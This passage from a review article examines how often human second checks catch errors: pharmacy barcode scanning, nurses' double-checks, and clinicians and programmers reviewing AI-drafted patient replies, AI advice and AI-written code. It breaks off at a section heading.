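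More recent figures come mostly from error reports. In Finland, scanning every package became mandatory in 2019 under European rules against falsified medicines, and pharmacies added a feature that compares the package with the product selected on the computer. Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, found that reported errors fell slowly from 3,913 in 2015 to 3,578 in 2018, then dropped to 2,117 in 2020. Wrong strengths roughly halved between 2018 and 2020, and wrong quantities or pack sizes fell by 78%.

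If a pharmacist selects the wrong product on the computer, the Finnish system cannot catch the mistake, because the package will match the wrong selection. This may be one reason wrong strengths still made up 44% of reported errors in 2020. Patients noticed half of the reported errors, so many others probably went unreported.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, studied a large hospital in Taiwan that introduced three technologies in turn. Reported errors fell from 0.0063% of medication orders in 2017 to 0.0014% after all three were in place. The larger gains came with automated cabinets and with drawers that light up and unlock only for the right drug. There was no significant improvement when the hospital added barcodes to the cabinets. Even the 2017 rate was about 120 times lower than the 0.75% that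 Cina's team found by inspection, which suggests that most errors went unreported.

In a 2023 survey, 73.6% of US hospitals used barcodes or similar codes to verify doses during dispensing (Almogaber, *Embracing technology in hospital pharmacy*, 2024). Some Japanese hospitals have a system that also weighs the medicine to check the quantity, which a barcode alone cannot do. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* (2025) notes that such systems sometimes raise alarms even when both the drug and the quantity are correct.

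Pharmacists interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026) said scanning saved time because it could replace a colleague's check that the drug was correct. A scanner is probably better than a colleague at that check, but the colleague might also have noticed a missing warning label or questioned the order. A pharmacy that drops the second check therefore needs another way to catch those errors.

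## Nurses double-checking medicines

Nurses are usually the last people to handle a drug before the patient receives it, and many hospitals require a second nurse to check it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces this rule to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of adding a backup in case one part fails. Nobody tested at the time whether the second check reduced errors. Johanna Westbrook, a health services researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, has since led two of the main studies of the practice.

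In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the whole dose without knowing the other's result, whereas in a primed double-check the second nurse already knows what the first one found. *Independent Double Checks*, 2019 guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects five units and, because of confirmation bias, may see five units even if the syringe holds fifty.

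### A trial of independent double-checks

In a randomized trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026, Westbrook and colleagues measured how much a second, independent check adds. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. In each, two nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors, checking some sets alone and others as a pair. The researchers randomized the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error.

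Nurses found 66.3% of the errors when they checked alone and 77.7% with an independent double-check. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, a pair would have missed 11.4% of the errors (0.337 × 0.337) and found 88.6%. So the second check caught about a third of the errors that a single check missed, rather than the two-thirds expected if the misses were independent.

The second check may have recovered less than a third of the missed errors. The two detection rates differ by 17% in relative terms, but after adjusting for other factors the researchers put the improvement at 11%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 21%. An 11% improvement would raise detection from 66.3% to 73.6%, so the second check would have recovered only about a fifth of the missed errors.

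The benefit depended on the nurses' experience:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses gained a lot from a second check, and their rate came close to what would be expected if the two nurses missed errors independently. Early-career nurses showed no clear gain, because although their rate was six points lower with a double-check, the difference nearly disappeared after adjustment and could easily be due to chance.

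The difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance. After adjustment, double-checking changed early-career nurses' detection rate by between −14% and +11%, and experienced nurses' by between +11% and +44%. Still, one trial with 82 nurses is weak evidence for treating the groups differently. It is also unclear why experienced nurses did worse than early-career nurses when they checked alone, though perhaps checking becomes more automatic with practice.

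An independent double-check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check (interval two to eight minutes). The trial did not test whether one nurse would have found as many errors by using the extra time for a second look. ISMP says that rechecking one's own work hours or days later has proved useful, but that people are better at finding other people's errors than their own.

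Both detection rates may be higher than they would be at work, as in other tests with planted errors. This should affect the comparison between the two methods less, since the nurses used both under the same conditions.

### Why the second check adds so little

A double-check can fail because both nurses miss the same error. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices distinguishes errors that arise in a person's head, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip in a calculation but may well misread the same label. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey by Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, nearly half of the nurses agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check.

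Nurses may also try less hard when they know someone else will check. Psychologists call this social loafing and have observed it in people clapping or pulling on a rope together. The trial's researchers looked for it by comparing nurses who checked alone with those who checked first in a pair. Early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. If that ratio applies to the 73% of errors they found alone, they found only about 58% as first checkers, and the second checker then raised this to 67%.

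Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs. Since pairs found more errors than single nurses did, this must refer to what each nurse found individually. If each nurse's detection rate fell from 66.3% to 59.7% in a pair, and the two nurses' misses were independent, the pair would find 83.8% of the errors. By this rough calculation, worse individual checking explains about 5 of the 11 percentage points between the expected 88.6% and the actual 77.7%. The other 6 would come from errors that both nurses tended to miss.

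However, the researchers measured how many errors nurses found, not how hard they tried. First checkers might also have done worse because working with a partner distracted them.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured effort directly, though in volunteers instead of nurses. They searched 320 blurred images for a letter E that rarely appeared, using a tool that sharpened one small area at a time, so Cymek could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. Some volunteers knew they were working alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair and that neither could see the other's results. In fact, everyone worked alone, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

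Volunteers who believed they had a partner inspected as much of the images as those who worked alone, and for about as long. Single volunteers found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the single volunteers' rate would be expected to find 63.7% (Cymek gives 64.9%, but the other figures don't produce that result). Pairs did better than this because each member found 46% to 50% of the targets, though the difference from people working alone could be due to chance. If partners' misses were independent at those rates, a pair would find 73%, close to the actual result.

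The pairs of volunteers came much closer to independence than the nurses did. A letter in an image is equally visible to anyone who looks at the right spot, but a drug error may be hard to notice for any nurse who lacks a particular piece of knowledge. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for single volunteers.

In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors could see what the first had marked. They spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone. So a second check can add something even when the second person has seen the first person's marks, if they search the whole image.

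How much people relax may depend on who checked first. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first checker was less reliable. If nurses behave the same way, a second check will be least thorough when the first nurse has a good reputation, and that nurse's errors will be more likely to be missed.

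### Double-checks on hospital wards

Nurses very rarely do independent double-checks on the wards. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent double-check for 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%), a primed double-check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete one or none for 231 (6.5%).

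A reviewer compared the observers' notes with the patients' records, without knowing which doses had been double-checked, and found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

This is good evidence that primed double-checks do not prevent most errors, but not that they are useless. The comparison group had only 231 doses, and nurses may have skipped the second check when a dose seemed simple. After adjustment, the odds of an error with a double-check could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher than without one. The researchers also counted errors in the doses patients received, not errors the second nurse caught. Some of the errors they counted, such as giving an infusion at the wrong rate,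 could have happened after the check.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made a second check optional. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Most of the difference came from wrong doses. A second check may help more when a nurse asks for it because of a specific doubt. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not doing two things at once, so they may have made fewer errors because they were working more carefully.

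The checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check. With about 1,800 doses a day, 69% of which required one, the hospital used about 133 hours of nursing time a day on second checks, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year. (Westbrook's 2026 article cites the same study for a hospital with more than 3,000 doses a day, where second checks took about 300 hours a day and cost about $4.5 million a year.)

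These figures leave out the time nurses spend looking for a colleague. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do not double-check as required (*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, 2026). The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no free colleague. Some nurses thought the check unnecessary. In some studies, compliance improved with reminders, training and barcode systems that record who checked what, but few researchers have evaluated these measures well. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said independent double-checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

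Nurses and doctors skip many steps even during a training exercise about double-checking. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital to prepare morphine for a mannequin and planted four errors. Between 55% and 63% of pairs found each error. The researchers listed seven steps of a proper double-check, such as reading the original prescription and confirming the patient's identity. The typical pair did one. Nearly half checked the dose, but only 24% confirmed the patient's identity.

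Pairs of doctors noticed the patient's recorded allergy more often than pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants (75% compared with 47%), but noticed the expired drug less often (46% compared with 69%). A doctor and a nurse might therefore catch more errors together than two people with the same training, though the experiment did not include such mixed pairs.

### Comparing information and judging an order

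A second check seems to help more with some errors than with others. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis. ISMP gives the results for the two planted errors:

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double-check |
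|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

If the two nurses had missed errors independently, detection would have risen to only 79% for the vial and 17% for the dose, so the second nurse seems to have helped more than in Westbrook's trial. But the groups had only 21 and 22 pairs, and the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach also note in *What are we doing when we double check?* (2020) that the single and double checks involved different drugs.

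Pfeiffer and colleagues think nurses found the wrong dose less often because, like pharmacists looking for unsafe orders, they had to use judgement instead of just comparing the label with the order. The researchers call this use of judgement a plausibility review.

Discussion between the nurses did not always help. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* describes cases in which the first nurse suspected an error but a more experienced second nurse talked them out of it. A pair can therefore miss an error that one of its members had found, as happened in one of Panko's groups of spreadsheet checkers.

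### What a checklist can and cannot do

In 2010, White and colleagues tested whether a better checklist would help the second nurse. Ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed, while other actors played patients and interrupted the nurses. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one.

The researchers made three changes. They put the first items in the same order as the pump's screens, so that nurses would read the pump before they saw what it was supposed to show. They added an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the drug label, and a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense.

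| Type of error | Found with old checklist | Found with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Label does not match order | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Clinical decision error | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sum of the four types | 63 of 130 (48%) | 76 of 130 (58%) |
| Total stated in the article | 49 of 130 (38%) | 71 of 130 (55%) |

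The counts for the four types do not add up to the stated totals. The article also gives 51 of 60 as 90%, when it is 85%. The journal has since published a correction, and the overall rates are best treated as uncertain. Nurses caught more errors with the new checklist by either calculation, 13 more if the four types are added up and 22 more according to the stated totals.

The counts for wrong patients do match their percentages. The specific instruction raised detection from 15% to 80%, a difference far too large to be chance, even with only 20 errors for each checklist. Before the change, nurses often did not look at the armband at all, although the old checklist had an instruction to do so at the top. Making this step an item to complete got them to do it.

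Changing the order of the checklist items did not help nurses find wrongly programmed pumps. White and colleagues concluded that they had only moved the confirmation bias to a later step. A nurse who copies a wrong rate from the pump onto the checklist then expects to see that rate on the order. Pfeiffer and colleagues think this problem is unavoidable. Two people can count pills or calculate a dose independently, but a person comparing two numbers has to read one first, and that primes how they read the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that reading the digits from right to left might reduce the effect.

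The general reminder also failed. Nurses found none of the clinical decision errors, which they could have noticed only by using their knowledge of chemotherapy and the patient. Pfeiffer and colleagues suspect that people cannot easily switch from comparing numbers to thinking critically, and recommend doing the plausibility review at a different time or place, without interruptions. This idea is plausible, but White's experiment did not test it. It might also help to ask nurses a more specific question, such as whether this is the right day of the treatment cycle.

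### The dispute over what the evidence shows

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues' systematic review of 13 studies, concludes that there is not enough evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. The reviewers rated only three of the studies as good. Double-checks significantly reduced errors in one of these but not in another, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

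ISMP replied that all seven of the studies that compared error rates had found fewer errors with double-checks. If double-checking made no difference and each study was equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all seven favoring double-checks would be 1 in 128. But the studies could be biased in the same direction, because some relied on incident reports, which miss most errors, and nurses who double-check may be more careful in other ways. Westbrook's team counts three of the seven as showing no evidence of an effect, presumably because the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

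ISMP seems to be right on one point, the result of the good study in which the review found no effect. That study was apparently a Finnish one in which observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. ISMP says double-checks were associated with significantly fewer errors in it, and Westbrook's team, which included some of the reviewers, later reported the same, with 56% lower odds of an error. But the Finnish researchers did not define a double-check or assign nurses to do one.

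ISMP's argument that an independent double-check can reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5% is weaker, because it relies on the 95% detection rate from pharmacies. At the detection rates in the 2026 trial, a single nurse's check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 3.4%, and an independent double-check would reduce it to 2.2%. The second nurse would therefore stop about one more error per 100 doses.

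The two sides disagree less about what hospitals should do. ISMP recommends double-checks only for the few tasks where an error would do the most harm and no better safeguard exists, not for all high-risk drugs or all children. It considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and suggests saving double-checks for things such as infusion pump settings. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one.

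Hospitals that have stopped requiring double-checks have not reported more errors, but the evidence is limited. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues, in which an American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or lengths of stay. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria where staff reported four errors in seven months of single checks, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few reports, the true rate could have fallen by more than 80% or more than tripled.

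In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to make single checks the default in six clinical services at three groups of NHS hospitals, and to count errors by directly observing nurses before and after the change. The study has no randomized control group because it is meant to prepare for a larger trial. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be encouraged to ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, without handing over the whole check. In Westbrook's trial, however, experienced nurses missed more errors alone than less experienced nurses did, and only the experienced nurses benefited from a partner, which suggests that they may need a second check more.

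## People checking text and code written by AI

Someone checking an AI system's draft is in much the same position as the second nurse in a primed double-check, because both see a proposed answer before working out their own. Some of the studies below counted how many known errors people caught in AI-written work. Others measured how often people resisted an AI system's errors when it helped them make decisions.

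### Draft replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a test of whether doctors correct the mistakes in AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 such replies to fictitious patients.

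Four of the drafts contained an error. One misspelled a medicine's name, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was left uncorrected by at least 13 physicians, and the one about ketoacidosis by 15. Only one physician corrected all four.

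Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 left the error in, at least four per draft must have edited the text without correcting the error.

The rates are imprecise because only 20 physicians took part. For the ketoacidosis error, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 51% to 91%. A bigger limitation is that the test used only four errors, which cannot represent all the mistakes that AI systems make in such messages. A different four might have been much easier to catch. The test does show that most of a group of practising doctors can miss a dangerous error, and that this happened with more than one draft.

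The study had no comparison group that wrote replies unaided or checked a colleague's drafts, so it does not show that the AI drafts caused the misses. A doctor who failed to recognize ketoacidosis in a patient's message might also have missed it without a draft. The researchers also judged the physicians by their edits, so anyone who noticed the misspelling but thought it harmless counts as having missed it.

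In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply with an error.

At work, clinicians can ignore the drafts, and often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York City and found that overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%. If clinicians mostly use drafts that suit the case, fewer errors would reach patients than the simulation suggests, though a draft that looks suitable can still be wrong.

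Even less is known about clinical notes. Some doctors use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used such software for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors such as omissions and invented content. They could report only the errors they noticed, so their ratings cannot provide a detection rate. *From authoring to editing* argues that published evidence does not establish whether doctors review these notes well, or even whether they review them at all.

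### Pharmacists with an AI adviser

Lester and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, gave 30 US pharmacists a simpler task. They compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image of the right medicine, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI, in random order. In each set, 24 bottles contained the wrong medicine.

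Half of the pharmacists saw only yes-or-no advice on whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the AI's prediction.

| AI advice | Measure | No AI | Verdicts only | Verdicts and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejects a misfill | Misfills rejected | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly approves a misfill | Misfills rejected | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
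| Rightly approves a correct bottle | False alarms | 5.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Wrongly rejects a correct bottle | False alarms | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the misfilled bottles, close to the 79% that Cina's team measured in a hospital. Their d′ was about 2.5. With AI advice, which was usually right about misfills, they rejected 91% to 95% overall.

When the AI wrongly approved a misfill, pharmacists rejected it in 25 of 30 decisions if they saw the probabilities and in 23 of 30 if they did not. There were only 30 decisions in each group because the AI wrongly approved only two bottles and 15 pharmacists saw each kind of advice. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the probabilities protected pharmacists in these cases, but the evidence is weak because chance could easily produce a difference of two decisions.

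Together, the two groups rejected the misfill in 48 of 60 decisions (80%), almost exactly the rate for pharmacists working alone. There is no sign that wrong approvals made pharmacists miss more misfills, but a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and those two bottles may have been easier to check than most.

The AI's wrong rejections provide stronger evidence that bad advice influenced the pharmacists. The AI wrongly rejected 16 correct bottles (240 decisions per group), and the pharmacists' false alarms rose to 2.5 to 3.5 times the unaided rate.

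Pharmacists could check the advice against both images on the screen in a few seconds. A doctor reading a draft about a sick child has nothing so simple to compare it with, which may be why the physicians in Biro's test did so much worse.

### Doctors who give up a correct answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do when an AI system disagrees with them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After answering, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

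With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The results are much worse for the questions that CORA got wrong, which the published counts imply made up 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these before they saw CORA's answer but in only 31 afterwards, so their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. In the other 44, they were wrong both before and after.

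Whether they gave up a right answer depended strongly on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation can seem to support a wrong answer if it covers the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question. The physicians often failed to notice that this fact was missing, even though they were shown the passages with relevant sentences highlighted.

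The second row of the table includes only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to find a citation convincing and to change their minds. The difference between 35% and 92% is too large to be due to chance, but it may overstate the effect of the citations.

Radiologists have deferred to wrong advice even more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. The researchers showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

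| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI's was right | Correct ratings when the AI's was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm from bad advice, because the first column includes the benefit of good advice. A group given no advice would have shown how much of the drop came from each. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

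A trial with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found far less harm. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other errors, since they may have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

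### Reviewing code

Errors in AI-written code can be hard to see even in a few lines. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a different folder called "/safedir2", which it was supposed to block.

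McAleese and colleagues tested whether AI "critics", models that point out errors in another model's answers, could find bugs better than people. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors, who typically had five years of Python programming experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code and consult manuals.

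ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of ChatGPT trained to criticize code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The researchers give three main reasons why the reviewers missed bugs. The most important is that the reviewers made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to find.

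The first of these causes suggests that the AI critics caught more errors than people partly because they used a looser criterion for flagging errors, especially as they also raised more false alarms. People and the AI critics may therefore have differed less in sensitivity than in detection rates.

McAleese and colleagues also looked at ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate test, a second person rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, and only 6% of the answers got a similarly low rating. The second person therefore probably missed many real problems. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT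 had criticized, and a persuasive but mistaken criticism may have convinced some people.

These models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at writing and checking code. Human reviewers have not improved as much, so the gap in detection may now be wider.

AI comments can also narrow a reviewer's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 problems into 12 short programs written by people. They asked 29 developers to review some programs unaided and others with a review written by GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had reported and mostly concentrated on the places it had pointed to. GPT-4's reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

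In a third condition, Tufano's team gave developers a review listing all the planted problems and told them that an AI system had written it. These developers still took as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

### What reviewers report and what they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone has to approve. Sixty-five percent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than changes by people. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts after reviewing it, compared with 19% for a change written by a person.

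Records of actual reviews suggest this caution may fade. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The AI-written changes had not become smaller, so reviewers were not simply seeing easier cases.

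Reviewers could have become careless, as the paper suggests, but they could also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks. Nobody knew how many errors the changes contained, so the approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers missed more of them.

One company's records show no obvious harm from lenient review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured how often programmers submitted a bug fix within a week of an approved change. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, but they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work in general rather than more mistakes. The researchers could not link each fix to the change that caused the bug, and some bugs take longer than a week to appear.

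Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no human review. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it.

Nearly everyone in that survey (99.1%) said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This figure doesn't measure how often people miss bugs, since someone who had caught 999 and missed one would also answer yes. People who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often, with a correlation of 0.66. More experienced programmers tended to say they read more carefully, but that correlation was weaker, at 0.27.

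### Comparing AI errors with human errors

None of these experiments had the same people check for both natural AI errors and natural human errors on the same task. Several instead tested whether people check differently when they believe an AI system wrote the work, which is easier to arrange.

The largest of these studies is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested change to a piece of code. The researchers labelled the suggestion as coming from a person or an AI system, and varied whether it was correct and how complex the code was. The label had no clear effect, but participants accepted more incorrect suggestions when the code was complex.

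Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller experiments that did find effects. In 2020, Huang and colleagues reported that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that students who knew an AI system had written some code did more to check it and performed better on some measures. Labels may help a little in some tasks, but they change only what the checker believes, so these experiments cannot show whether AI systems make errors that are harder to see.

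OpenAI's study comes closer to comparing the errors themselves, because it used both bugs people had inserted into ChatGPT's code and bugs ChatGPT had made on its own. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch. But the researchers knew about ChatGPT's own bugs only because a person had already noticed them, so the study left out the ones that were hardest to notice.

To compare fairly how often checkers catch errors in human and AI work, researchers could give people and an AI system the same tasks, identify the errors in both sets of work by an independent method, and then give the work to checkers who do not know who produced it. They would also have to compare errors of the same kind. Otherwise, a difference in detection rates might only reflect that people make more typing errors and AI systems invent more facts.

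### Fluency, confidence, length and rarity

People's mistakes often come with warning signs. Someone who does not understand a subject may write about it vaguely, and someone in a hurry may leave typos that prompt the reader to look more closely. AI systems usually write wrong statements as fluently as right ones, so readers get fewer such warnings.

Fluent, assured language may plausibly make AI errors harder to catch, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had directly tested whether such language makes people more likely to accept an AI system's errors.

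*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) offers indirect evidence from the brain activity of 27 people who read AI-generated text, some of which contained invented content. The readers' brains responded differently to false words only when they recognized the words as false. The paper suggests that fluent, plausible text weakens the brain's usual reaction to a contradiction. But the experiment did not compare fluent text with clumsy text, and readers who did not know the facts would have had no contradiction to react to.

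Fluency also cannot explain all the misses in Biro's test. The misspelled medicine name was a visible flaw in the text, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians left it uncorrected, about as many as overlooked the clinical errors.

There is better evidence that people respond to signs of an answer's reliability other than tone of voice. In the pharmacy experiment, those who saw the AI's probabilities raised fewer false alarms when it wrongly rejected a bottle (13.8% compared with 18.8%). But they raised more false alarms when it rightly approved one (5.9% compared with 0.8%), so the probabilities seem to have made them less willing to follow the AI's advice, good or bad, on correct bottles.

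Citations can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which non-experts said they trusted AI answers more when these came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. They also cite a study in which visual explanations made radiologists quicker to defer to an AI system's diagnoses, both right and wrong. Anything that looks like evidence may therefore reassure checkers, whether or not it supports the answer.

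Long answers give a checker more to read and more places to overlook an error. AI systems can easily produce extra text, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that both errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts give doctors more to edit. Human code inspectors find fewer errors when a piece of code is too long, and many reviewers in Rahman's survey saw the small size of a change as a reason to trust AI-written code. But none of these studies varied the length of an AI system's text while keeping its errors the same, so the size of the effect is unknown.

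People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the rarity of AI errors may affect how many people catch more than any feature of the writing does. Most experiments with AI advice made errors unusually common. In Biro's study, 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, and in Dratsch's, 12 of the last 40 ratings were wrong. Lester and colleagues lowered their AI system's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would meet enough errors to study. At its normal accuracy, pharmacists would see wrong advice about 14 times less often and might become less careful.

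The pathology trial does not fit this prediction well. Its AI system was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, yet the pathologists rarely made mistakes by following it. But they differed from the other doctors in many ways, including their task and the quality of their AI system, so the trial does not rule out an effect of how rare the errors were. Testing for that effect would require giving similar people the same AI errors at different rates.

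## An estimate of how many AI errors careful reviewers miss

Researchers have tested people on too few AI errors to establish a general detection rate. The study of draft replies to patients used four errors, and in the pharmacy experiment the AI wrongly approved only two bottles. An estimate for AI work in general has to use detection rates from other kinds of checking, and it depends heavily on which kinds are comparable to checking AI work.

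### What the checker has to do

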